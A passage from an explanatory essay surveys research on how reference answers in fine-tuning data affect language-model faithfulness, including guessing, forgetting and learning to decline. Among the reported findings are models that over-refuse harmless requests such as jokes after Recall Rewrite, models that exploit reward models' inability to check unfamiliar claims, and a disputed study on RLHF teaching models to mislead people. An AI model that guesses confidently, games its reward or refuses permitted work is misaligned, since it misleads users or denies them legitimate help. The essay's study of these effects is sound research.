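These results are good evidence that the content of reference answers affects a model, but much weaker evidence about the protocol, because Dziri and colleagues changed several rules at once. The bot role alone can't explain how clean the edited data became. Removing every disclosure about the speaker would still have left roughly 30% of replies unsupported, by the earlier audit's figures, so the other rules, the editors or the checks must also have contributed to the improvement.

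The people and their working conditions changed too. Ten trained editors replaced a large crowd, and they worked on finished conversations with no partner waiting, answered a checklist before each edit and knew that someone would inspect their work. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers could have the same editors work under different rules, for example by giving half of them the bot role without the ban on outside information.

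Some of the published comparisons exaggerate the improvement. Dziri and colleagues used both human raters and an automatic critic, a program that classifies replies as faithful or not. They trained the critic on about 14,000 unsupported original replies and 20,000 faithful ones, many of them newly edited, so it could have learned to recognise the editors' style as well as faithfulness. According to the critic, correcting the data cut T5's rate of unsupported replies from 46.5% to 4.3%, a fall of 91%, but the human raters' judgments showed a fall of 58%. On CMU-DoG, the critic flagged 21.8% of the FaithDial version's replies as unsupported, while people flagged 48.4%.

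Q², an automatic measure that didn't use this training data, generates questions from a reply and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The Q² score rose only from 75.2 to 79.5, though Dziri and colleagues suspect that the measure misses partly supported replies.

The most striking result for honesty comes from 200 questions that the source couldn't answer. Raters approved 83.2% of the replies from a model trained on FaithDial and 33.3% of those from a model trained on the original data. But the FaithDial model also used contrastive training and the other used loss truncation, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the data. Ordinary T5 trained on each dataset would have been a better comparison.

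### Correcting the source to match the answer

Researchers can also fix a mismatch between an answer and its source by changing the source. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) did this in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, using a dataset in which crowdworkers described restaurants from lists of up to eight attributes, such as location and price. An earlier manual check had found that about 40% of the descriptions left out or added information. One list gave the location of a coffee shop called Cotto as the riverside, but the worker wrote that it was in the city centre. The researchers' program changed the list to "city centre" to match the worker's sentence, although nobody had checked where Cotto was.

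They measured a slot error rate:

slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong attributes) / all attributes in the list

Training on the cleaned data cut one small neural network's error rate from 15.94% to 0.97%. When a step was added that generated several descriptions and chose the one closest to the list, cleaning the data cut the rate from 4.27% to 0.12%. The rates fell this much even though the cleaning program itself made mistakes in about a fifth of the examples.

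The experiment provides little evidence about invention, because the network almost never invented anything. Missing attributes accounted for 15.77 of the original 15.94 percentage points of error. Correcting only the omissions in the training data reduced the error rate to 2.61%, while correcting only the additions left it at 13.09%. The result does show that when writers leave information out, a model trained on their text can learn to do the same, which matters for honesty if writers routinely drop caveats.

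The cleaned training set also contained far more distinct attribute lists (8,362 against 4,862), which may have helped. A second type of network improved only from 31.51% to 29.37%, so better data did little for a model that was poorly suited to the task.

### Deleting what the source doesn't support

Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, left the source unchanged and had workers trim the answer. They started with Wikipedia sentences that seemed to match a Wikipedia table. A worker highlighted the cells that supported the sentence, then deleted every phrase the cells didn't support, without adding any words. The worker could then replace one unclear reference, such as "she", with a name, and someone else corrected the grammar.

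One sentence covered the runner Gabriele Becker's German under-23 title and her selection for the 1995 World Championships. The title wasn't in the table, and the final version includes only that she competed at the championships, both individually and in the relay. Deletion shortened the average sentence from 26.6 words to 15.9.

Dividing the work into steps makes it easier to check. All three workers highlighted exactly the same cells 74% of the time, a much clearer measure of agreement than exists for freely written answers. A worker who can only delete also cannot invent information, though deleting a phrase such as "according to the club" could make a sentence more certain than its source.

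The same evaluators found unsupported content in 6.4% of the revised sentences and 23.8% of those from the best model trained on them, nearly the same pair of figures as for FaithDial and T5. For example, the model described a motorcycle season of six races as having eight. It made this mistake because it couldn't reliably count the rows of a table, not because the writers had taught it to.

Parikh and colleagues didn't train a model on the unrevised sentences, so their results can't show how much the revision helped. Some of ToTTo's inputs also needed repair, and *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output* (2024) set out to fix them, much as Dušek and colleagues had done with the restaurant lists.

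### Skipping the answers a model finds surprising

Rewriting thousands of answers is expensive. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed using the model's own loss to identify the bad ones. They classified 300 news headlines from a dataset that pairs headlines with article text, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One mentioned "Thursday" when the article gave no day. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, because a model can't predict a fact that isn't in its input.

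Loss truncation starts with ordinary training on all the data, since the loss is uninformative at first and even bad references can teach grammar. The program then keeps track of recent losses and ignores a fixed share of examples, those with the highest loss. Kang and Hashimoto justify this with an inequality:

distance² ≤ ½ × KL + 2c + c²

The distance is 0 if no judge could tell the model's text from the writers' and 1 if an ideal judge always could. The share of references dropped is c, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the distribution of the remaining references. Suppose a model matches 90% of references perfectly but could never produce the other 10%. Without truncation, KL is infinite and the inequality gives no useful limit on the distance. Dropping that 10% (c = 0.1) makes KL zero, so the distance is at most √0.21, or about 0.46.

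In the headline experiment, however, the researchers dropped 60% of the examples. At c = 0.6 the right-hand side is at least 1.56, which is more than the distance can be, so only the experimental results support the method there. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary method and 3.63 for headlines written by people. But the researchers had also picked outputs from the 10% that the model considered most likely, so the improvement can't be attributed to truncation alone.

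Truncation removes examples that the model finds improbable, so it works best when bad references are unusual. In Wizard of Wikipedia, most replies go beyond the source, and a model may not assign a low probability to remarks like "I love to surf". If few writers admit ignorance, "I don't know" may be the improbable answer, and truncation could remove the examples a developer most wants to keep. That may be why truncation reduced T5's unsupported replies only to 42.5%, while rewriting the data reduced them to 23.2%.

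An explicit filter can have the same drawback. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) describes training T5 on about 12,000 Wizard of Wikipedia examples that avoided the first person, reused the source's words and passed an automatic test of whether the source supported them. This version scored better than T5 trained on the full data on every automatic measure, but some of the improvement was to be expected because the filter used the same measures as the evaluation. Excluding the first person also removes responses such as "I'm not sure".

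### Removing one part of a dataset

More recent evidence comes from ClimateGPT, a model based on Meta's Llama 2 (2023) that answers questions about climate science. It receives passages from reports and papers along with each question. *Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) found that the model mostly ignored these passages. They supported only 30% of its claims, compared with 25% when it answered without seeing them.

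The cause appears to be how the project collected its demonstrations. Writers without climate expertise composed answers and listed the web pages they had used. A program then picked the part of each page that seemed most relevant and presented it as the source, mixed with irrelevant paragraphs. In this group's answers to open questions, only 43% of the claims followed from the selected text. The other claims may have been true, and may even have appeared elsewhere on the page. Experts supplied their own passages, but only for crucial claims, and the figure for their answers was 52%. For senior experts it was 93%, based on only 74 answers.

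Thulke and colleagues removed the non-experts' answers that came with passages, about 4% of the training examples, and repeated the fine-tuning. They then tried removing other parts as well.

| Training data | Claims supported by the passages |
|---|---|
| Everything | 30% |
| Without the non-experts' answers that came with passages | 57% |
| Also without tasks based on a text in the prompt, such as summaries | 49% |
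| Also without open questions that came with no passage | 58% |
| Without any of these three groups | 53% |

ClimateGPT used passages better after most of the examples showing how to use them were removed from its training data. A model trained on answers unrelated to the accompanying passages can learn to ignore passages. It seems to have learned to rely on the provided text from the summaries, since their prompts contained the source text and 90% of the claims followed from it. The deleted examples also included about a thousand answers with 91% support, so deleting more selectively might have worked better.

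A version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split the answers into claims and judged each one. Its judgments aren't reliable. On a set of answers that people had labeled, it agreed with 93.7% of the "faithful" labels but only 29.5% of the "not faithful" ones, although the labels were noisy. The improvement was similar when measured with a different detection program, with fully supported answers rising from 6% to 34%. On a separate set of questions about climate policy, the share of supported claims rose from 44% to 58%.

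Truthfulness probably improved less than faithfulness. When Thulke and colleagues checked claims against their whole collection of climate documents, the share of supported claims rose only from 61% to 69%. These figures are rough and probably low estimates of how many claims were true, because the search sometimes missed relevant evidence.

Developers may be able to keep more of the data by finding a passage that supports each claim instead of deleting the answer. A protocol could collect these passages earlier by asking writers to mark the sentence that supports each claim as they write it. If writers only provide a link, someone else has to guess which part of the page they used.

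### Larger and newer models

Large models have needed far fewer corrected examples. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. Two medical students marked every fact that the accompanying hospital notes didn't support. Those facts may still have been correct, since the doctors knew their patients and may have relied on other records. The researchers then removed or replaced the marked facts and trained one copy of the largest Llama 2 model on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones.

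This is close to the ideal test of how reference answers affect a model, because the notes, the number of examples and most of the wording stayed the same. The students judged summaries of 20 new cases without knowing which model had written them. Unsupported facts fell from 52 to 31, or from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The summaries stayed about the same length and left out about as many key facts, but contained more medical jargon. The counts varied so much between summaries that 20 cases are too few to rule out chance.

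GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, received five examples in its prompt instead of further training. It produced 14 unsupported facts with the original examples, 8 with the cleaned ones and 9 with none. The numbers are small, but they suggest that bad examples can make a capable model less faithful than it would be with none, while good ones may add little.

Both models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison on a leading model of 2026. Newer models tend to start from a better position. In Thulke and colleagues' 2025 tests, a small version of Llama 3.1 supported 67% of its claims and GPT-4o supported 72%, though the researchers hadn't corrected either model's training data. Thulke and colleagues assume that training after pretraining explains most of the difference between models, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of pretraining.

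Later training can also weaken what a model learns from corrected demonstrations. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes some failures of faithfulness to alignment training. It measures, at successive points in training, whether the model prefers faithful or unfaithful summaries of the same prompt. Running that test before and after each training stage would show whether a model keeps the habits it learned from corrected answers.

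## Training on answers the model could not have known

Checking reference answers against a source can't catch every bad example, because an accurate answer may still train a model to state something it cannot know.

### When the writer knows more than the model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. The Decoder reports that he described a pretrained model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. A demonstration that gives the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to state what it knows if it already has that fact, but one that names the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches it to answer without knowing if the title *Solo* is new to it.

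*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) describes two possible outcomes in the second case. The model may memorise this one title, which is harmless but helps little with other questions. Or it may generalise, which is normally the goal of fine-tuning, and become more likely to produce a plausible title whenever it doesn't know the real one.

Suppose writers answer 100 questions correctly, and a model learns from them to always answer. It is then asked 100 similar questions, of which it knows the answers to 60 and guesses the other 40. If 5% of its guesses are right, it gives 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones. A model that had learned to answer only when it knew would give 60 right answers and no wrong ones, and would say it didn't know the other 40. Fact-checking the writers' answers would not reveal this problem, because the writers never guessed and their answers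 were all correct.

Leo Gao had described the same mismatch and its reverse in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* ("behavior cloning" means imitation). In the reverse case, suppose the writers don't know the answers to 30 of another 100 questions and say so, but the model knows 20 of those 30. If it imitates them, it will claim not to know 20 answers that it does know. Gao thought this was usually less dangerous than guessing.

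| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer knows and answers** | It learns to say what it knows | It learns to guess |
| **The writer doesn't know and says so** | It learns to withhold what it knows | It learns to admit ignorance |

The writer is honest in all four cells. Neither the writer nor a reviewer can tell from the text which column a demonstration belongs in, because that depends on what the model knows.

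Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two good objections. One pointed out that OpenAI's fine-tuned InstructGPT models made up less information than GPT-3, which seems to contradict his argument. But Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks where the model was given a text, and Goldberg's argument covers only questions a model must answer from memory. Another reader doubted that a gap in the model's knowledge would persist, since fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole model. The model could then learn that the film is called *Solo*, though whether it does is an empirical question.

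### What happens as a model learns new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran one of the first controlled tests in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a now-obsolete Google model, and short factual questions such as who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared, as happened for 36% of them. The model's top answer was right every time for 24% of the facts.

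They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts, but much more slowly than it learned to repeat the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had picked up most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and its accuracy had fallen. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in an equation, with accuracy in per cent:

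accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the examples are unknown to the model, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four percentage points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data.

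A model can learn new facts in fine-tuning, but in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, learning them made the model less accurate about other things. It isn't obvious that a habit of guessing caused this. When they trained the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning was still 95.6% at the best stopping point, then fell to 55.8% with further training. A model that has learned to guess when it doesn't know an answer should still get these questions right.

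Training only on the facts the model knew best led to 40.5% accuracy overall, compared with 43.6% for training on facts the model got right only some of the time. A developer who kept only the best-known facts would therefore lose some of the benefit of fine-tuning.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked more directly at what a model says when it doesn't know the answer. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the separate answers to many unfamiliar questions, but can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them. After finetuning, it should give that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

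One experiment tested this by training Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were all B or C, while those to the familiar ones were spread evenly over A to D. As new questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C.

In another experiment, the researchers trained three copies of a language model on trivia questions. They trained the first only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that response more often when questions were unfamiliar. The third copy's training data had the same number of "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and it gave that response about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

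A model can learn to admit ignorance honestly only if the admissions in its training data accompany questions it can't answer, so counting them doesn't show whether it will. Writers who don't know which questions the model can answer will place admissions correctly only by luck, or because obscure facts tend to be hard for people and models alike. FaithDial's editors had the same problem, since they admitted ignorance whenever a passage lacked the answer.

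### Rewriting answers to fit one model

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the kind of data that developers use to train general assistants. They took 3,468 English demonstrations from OpenAssistant, a public crowdsourced collection, and adapted the answers to what a particular model knew. Their main tests used Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba.

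A second model, GPT-5 mini, split each answer into an average of 18.5 claims. It set aside opinions and simple reasoning, which left about 40,000 claims that required knowledge. For each of these it wrote five questions, and the untrained Qwen model answered each question twice. GPT-5 mini then compared the ten answers with the claim. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About a fifth of the claims failed this test, and GPT-5 mini removed them from the reference answers. In 302 demonstrations too little was left, so it replaced the whole answer with a refusal. Becker and colleagues call the method Recall Rewrite.

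One writer explained that dark matter is thought to make up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen put the figure at 27% in all ten of its answers, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The program deleted the writer's true and useful statement because Qwen would have been stating something it did not know.

The program also made plain mistakes. Someone asked whether a person who has eaten no food today has eaten any pizza, given that all pizzas are food. The writer correctly answered no. The program found no unknown claims in that answer but still replaced it with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." In 114 of the 302 refusals, it had classed a quarter or fewer of the knowledge claims as unknown.

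Becker and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of Qwen on different versions of the data and asked each for biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker compared every claim with the person's Wikipedia page. The last column gives FActScore, a common measure that averages the share of supported claims over all 500 people and counts a refusal as 100%.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
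|---|---|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Replaced with the base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| The base model's own answers, fact-checked and rewritten | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Human answers without the claims the model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Letting the model supply its own answers didn't help, presumably because those answers included its false guesses. An earlier method called UNIT, which removes improbable claims, raised the share of supported claims by nine points with hardly any loss of correct information. That may be the best evidence in the table for Schulman's argument, because the improvement didn't come from refusing to answer.

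### Counting a refusal as a correct answer

Recall Rewrite has by far the highest FActScore, at 76.4, but each refusal counts as 100. Its 252 refusals out of 500 requests contribute just over 50 points of that score, and the 248 biographies it wrote averaged about 52%.

The rise from 36.0% to 56.2% overstates how much the biographies improved, even though it excludes refusals, because the Recall Rewrite model mostly refused to write about the people it knew least. On the 248 people whom both models described, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, so 49% were true. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56% true. By this calculation, writing more accurately about the same people accounts for less than eight of the 20 points, and choosing whom to write about accounts for the rest.

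Refusing the right requests also helps. The ordinary model wrote biographies of 248 people whom the other model refused to describe, and in 224 of these biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 false claims from the biographies, but also 2,500 true ones.

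The model was worse at choosing when to refuse in a second test, which covered 500 subjects of many kinds, including products and places. The share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and refusals rose from 2 to 55. For example, the model refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although the ordinary model made 21 claims about the drug, all correct.

The number of refusals in the training data strongly affects the results. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of the 302 refusals, the model refused to write 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were supported. So removing unknown claims and adding refusals both seem to contribute, and the main comparison does not separate their effects.

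### Changing only the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test to isolate the effect of unknown claims. They changed only which knowledge claims stayed in the answers, and kept the prompts, the 302 refusals and the number of other answers (1,777) the same.

| Share of these claims that the model knew | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
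| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The two lower levels barely differ, whereas the middle figure should be about 45% if each unknown claim did the same amount of harm. The other test shows the same pattern (84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%).

Kang and colleagues' results suggest a reason. All three models were trained on the same refusals, but only the first model's data consistently paired a lack of knowledge with refusing. The other two datasets also often paired it with confident claims, so those models were trained less consistently to refuse when they lacked knowledge. On this reading, even a moderate number of claims the model could not have known can cancel the effect of the refusals, and adding more such claims then makes little difference.

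The test doesn't show where between 50% and 100% the change occurs. A developer would need to know this because the model knew 79% of the knowledge claims in the original answers. The test also covers only one model, and the answers became shorter as the share of known claims fell, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6.

### New facts that disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue instead that these errors are a form of forgetting, because new facts disturb similar facts that the model has already stored. They count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their explanation better fits the loss of well-known facts in the 2024 experiment.

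They first reproduced the earlier result on newer models, mainly a small version of Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it knew well. Its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then dropped about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, its final accuracy was 96%.

Kaplan and colleagues then compared three possible causes. The model might have learned to answer regardless of what it knows, as Schulman argued. It might have run out of room for new facts. Or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no prior knowledge of either kind and learned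 both completely, so if the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge or a lack of room, both kinds should have done equal damage.

Training on a million new facts about places with name-like identifiers lowered the model's accuracy on real places it had known by 39 percentage points. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale tested. Kaplan and colleagues also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by random characters, using 10,000 facts of each kind. The model forgot more when its internal representation of the new places more closely resembled that of real cities.

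| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model's memory as a table that matches a representation of each place to an answer. Because the representations overlap, changing one entry slightly changes others. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also affects Milan:

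change in Milan's score for Greece ≈ step size × push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once another country's score exceeds Italy's. Learning one new fact rarely changes the scores enough to cause this, but the small changes from many new facts add up. Their typical combined size grows with the square root of the product of the number of new facts and the average squared overlap, so both the number and the similarity of the new facts should matter.

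The formula doesn't fit the published similarities numerically. With those values, it predicts that a million random identifiers should disturb Milan about six times as much as 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers did less damage. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account that predicts only which conditions cause more forgetting. Other measurements support interference more directly. Training on name-like places changed the model's internal representations of real places by about 11%, compared with 5% for random identifiers.

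A developer can reduce forgetting by changing the training method, without changing the answers. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then continued training on all the facts, with a penalty whenever the model's predictions moved away from the copy's. This method, called self-distillation, cut the loss of old knowledge from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words, also prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

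The effect was smaller on realistic data. After ordinary training on 15,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, a public dataset, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting level.

### Two failures with different remedies

Kaplan and colleagues take their results as evidence against Schulman's account, and the evidence is strong for the errors they measured. But their main test contains only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so the score wouldn't change if a model kept all its old knowledge and began inventing biographies of people it had no information about.

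Becker and colleagues' biographies have the opposite limitation, because they show how often a model makes unsupported claims about mostly obscure people but not whether it once knew the correct facts. The findings of the two studies can therefore both be correct.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What it suggests for a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Right answers to a mixture of known and unknown facts, so forgetting and guessing appear together | Stop training early, or change the answers to questions the model can't answer |
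| Kang and colleagues | The kind of answer a model gives when it lacks knowledge | Put "I don't know" on questions the model can't answer |
| Becker and colleagues | Unsupported claims, mostly about people the model knows little about | Remove claims the model can't recall |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Loss of facts the model knew before | Protect old knowledge during training, or avoid new facts that resemble it |

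To prevent guessing, a developer has to use the model during data collection. The writing screen could show ten of the base model's attempts at each question, so that writers can see whether it knows the answer. Or writers could work normally, and a program could adapt their answers afterwards. Becker and colleagues' program cost $44 to run on the whole dataset, much less than hiring people to rewrite 3,468 answers, but it produced unnecessary refusals, so someone would need to check the results.

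The adapted answers fit only the model they were adapted for. Qwen failed to recall 20.6% of the knowledge claims, while OLMo 3, a larger model from the Allen Institute for AI, failed to recall 19.3%. A newer model might know the correct figure for dark matter, and training on the shortened answer would then teach it to leave out something it knows. So developers should keep the original answers and adapt them again for each model. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta did something similar with Llama 3 in 2024, choosing examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

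To prevent forgetting, a developer needs to know whether the answers introduce many new facts about things that resemble what the model already knows, such as little-known people with ordinary names. Telling writers to hedge probably wouldn't help much, because "I think Bergadena is in Greece" still teaches the model to associate Bergadena with Greece.

Putting the relevant source in the prompt could reduce both problems, because the model could take the fact from the prompt instead of recalling it. Gao thought this impractical, because writers rely on so much background knowledge that a developer is bound to leave some of it out. The model then guesses at the missing information without indicating that it is guessing.

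### Teaching a model to decline

The most direct way to prevent guessing is to find out which questions a model can't answer and train it to decline them. Hanning Zhang and others introduced an early method of this kind, R-Tuning, in 2023. Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version on a dataset in which the model knew half the answers, replacing the other half with "I don't know."

At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% for an ordinary model that answered everything. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. The model lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided, which is a good trade unless wrong answers do very little harm. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes, while the ordinary model's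 had dropped to 38.8%.

This result doesn't settle which account is correct, because replacing the answers removed both the examples of answering without knowledge and the new facts that could have interfered with facts the model already knew.

Models can also learn to refuse too often. In a test with questions about invented concepts, Becker and colleagues' ordinary model refused 44% of the questions that had no answer and about 12% of those that did. Recall Rewrite raised these figures to 66% and 27%. In another test, the model with Recall Rewrite refused nearly half of the answerable questions. It also refused requests for jokes, poems and riddles, which don't require knowledge of a particular fact. The rewriting program had mistakenly answered similar requests, including "Tell me a funny joke!", with refusals, and the model seems to have learned from them.

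More recent methods try to avoid whole-answer refusals. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) describes two from 2025. SEAL lets a model reject training words that don't fit its knowledge, and NOVA filters out demonstrations that a model finds unfamiliar. In PRISM's own method, a program marks the factual parts of each answer and estimates how well supported each sentence is. During training, an extra penalty lowers the model's confidence in the words of risky claims. This improved factual accuracy on the models tested, and worked best when applied lightly.

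None of this adds "I think" or "I'm not sure" to an answer. Users don't see the probabilities behind a sentence, so a model could become less certain of a date and still state it as a fact. A developer who wants a model to express doubt honestly still needs demonstrations that express doubt on questions where the model is unsure.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that has learned to decline questions may stop doing so if later training or testing penalises it for declining. Adam Kalai and others argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common methods of training and evaluation reward guessing and penalise admitting uncertainty. In the 100-question example, the model that guesses gets 62 right and the one that admits ignorance gets 60. A benchmark that counts only right answers would rank the guessing model higher, despite its 38 false statements. FActScore has the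 opposite flaw, because it gives full marks for refusing.

Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test how scoring affects guessing. Both versions of their experiment used the same questions and correct answers, and in both a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In the first version, saying "I don't know" also lost 3 points, so even a wild guess was worth trying. In the second, it scored 0, so a guess was worth making only if it was more than 60% likely to be right. A random choice among four options loses 1.75 points on average. As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first scoring rule increasingly guessed, while those trained with the second increasingly declined to answer.

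### Whether later training repairs the habit

Schulman expected reinforcement learning to fix much of this problem. He thought demonstrations could teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but not when to do so, because that depends on what the model knows. Rewards can teach this because they are based on the model's own answers. Goldberg adds that demonstrations are still necessary, because a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it.

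OLMo 3's developers published copies of the model from successive stages of training, which give some idea of what later training achieves. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), then used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Becker and colleagues had each copy write the same 500 biographies and compared the copies with their own Recall Rewrite version of OLMo, which had no later training.

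| Version of OLMo 3 | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| After preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| Recall Rewrite only | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

Between the first and third stages, false claims fell from about 10,500 to 4,500, while true claims rose slightly. Recall Rewrite did worse with both models because it lost many true claims each time. This result shows that a model that invents biographies can learn to do so less often without becoming less informative overall.

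Later training brought no similar improvement on the broader set of 500 subjects, where the share of supported claims was 77.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 76.6% after preference training and 78.5% at the end. The Recall Rewrite version reached 82.7%. Later training may have taught OLMo to be careful about obscure people in particular, but Becker and colleagues didn't examine its training data for examples of this. Each stage also used new data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the examples.

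Preference training can only discourage guesses if it reliably gives them lower scores. Schulman pointed out that people who rank answers often lack the information to check them, and that a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much. Kang and colleagues found that reward models, which learn to score answers, tended to rate any unfamiliar claim as true when all the unfamiliar claims in their training data were true. A language model trained on such scores could get high scores by making claims that the reward model can't score accurately. Kang and colleagues got more accurate biographies and plot summaries by training the reward model to give low scores when it was uncertain.

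It is less clear whether preference training makes models better at misleading people. A paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025 concluded that it does, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports errors in that paper's experiment. It describes the errors as serious enough to threaten the conclusion, but offers only partial evidence that correcting them would change the result.

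Becker and colleagues leave open whether the gains from adapted demonstrations survive later training or add to its effects, and nobody seems to have tested this. A developer could do so by training one copy of OLMo on the original OpenAssistant answers and another on the rewritten ones, then putting both through the same preference and reinforcement learning stages.

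## Whether dishonesty learned in one task spreads to others

A writer who invents a hobby in small talk might teach a model to do the same in small talk, or to say whatever sounds good on any subject. Models trained on FaithDial's corrected conversations also stayed closer to the source in other dialogue datasets, so good habits can spread at least between similar tasks. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test its honesty on another give better evidence of whether habits spread further.

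### Inferring the speaker

Text on the internet comes from writers of varying reliability, and a model can predict the next word better if it can tell what kind of writer produced the text. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to separate truth from falsehood this way. Reliable sources tend to share a style and agree on many facts. A model could therefore learn to represent a truthful type of writer and an untruthful one, then answer as whichever type the prompt suggests.

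Suppose half of all speakers are right 90% of the time on every subject, and the other half 20% of the time. Someone gets three facts right on three subjects. The chance that this speaker is the reliable type is then

0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.2³) = 99%

so the speaker has about an 89% chance of being right on a fourth subject. If accuracy on one subject had nothing to do with accuracy on another, the estimate would stay at 55%.

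Joshi and colleagues tested this idea by training a small model from scratch on equations. Each equation began with a speaker's label, and each symbol had a true and a false meaning. A symbol between 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false one (subtraction). Three speakers used all four symbols. Four new speakers used only three, and the researchers checked which meaning the model predicted they would give the fourth.

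In one version, two of the three established speakers were truthful about nearly everything and the third about almost nothing. The model predicted that a newcomer who had been truthful about three symbols would be truthful about the fourth, and that an untruthful newcomer would remain untruthful. In the other version, each established speaker was truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap. The data still included true answers for every symbol, but no speaker was generally truthful. The model predicted that even the most truthful newcomer would get the fourth symbol wrong, because the most similar established speaker did.

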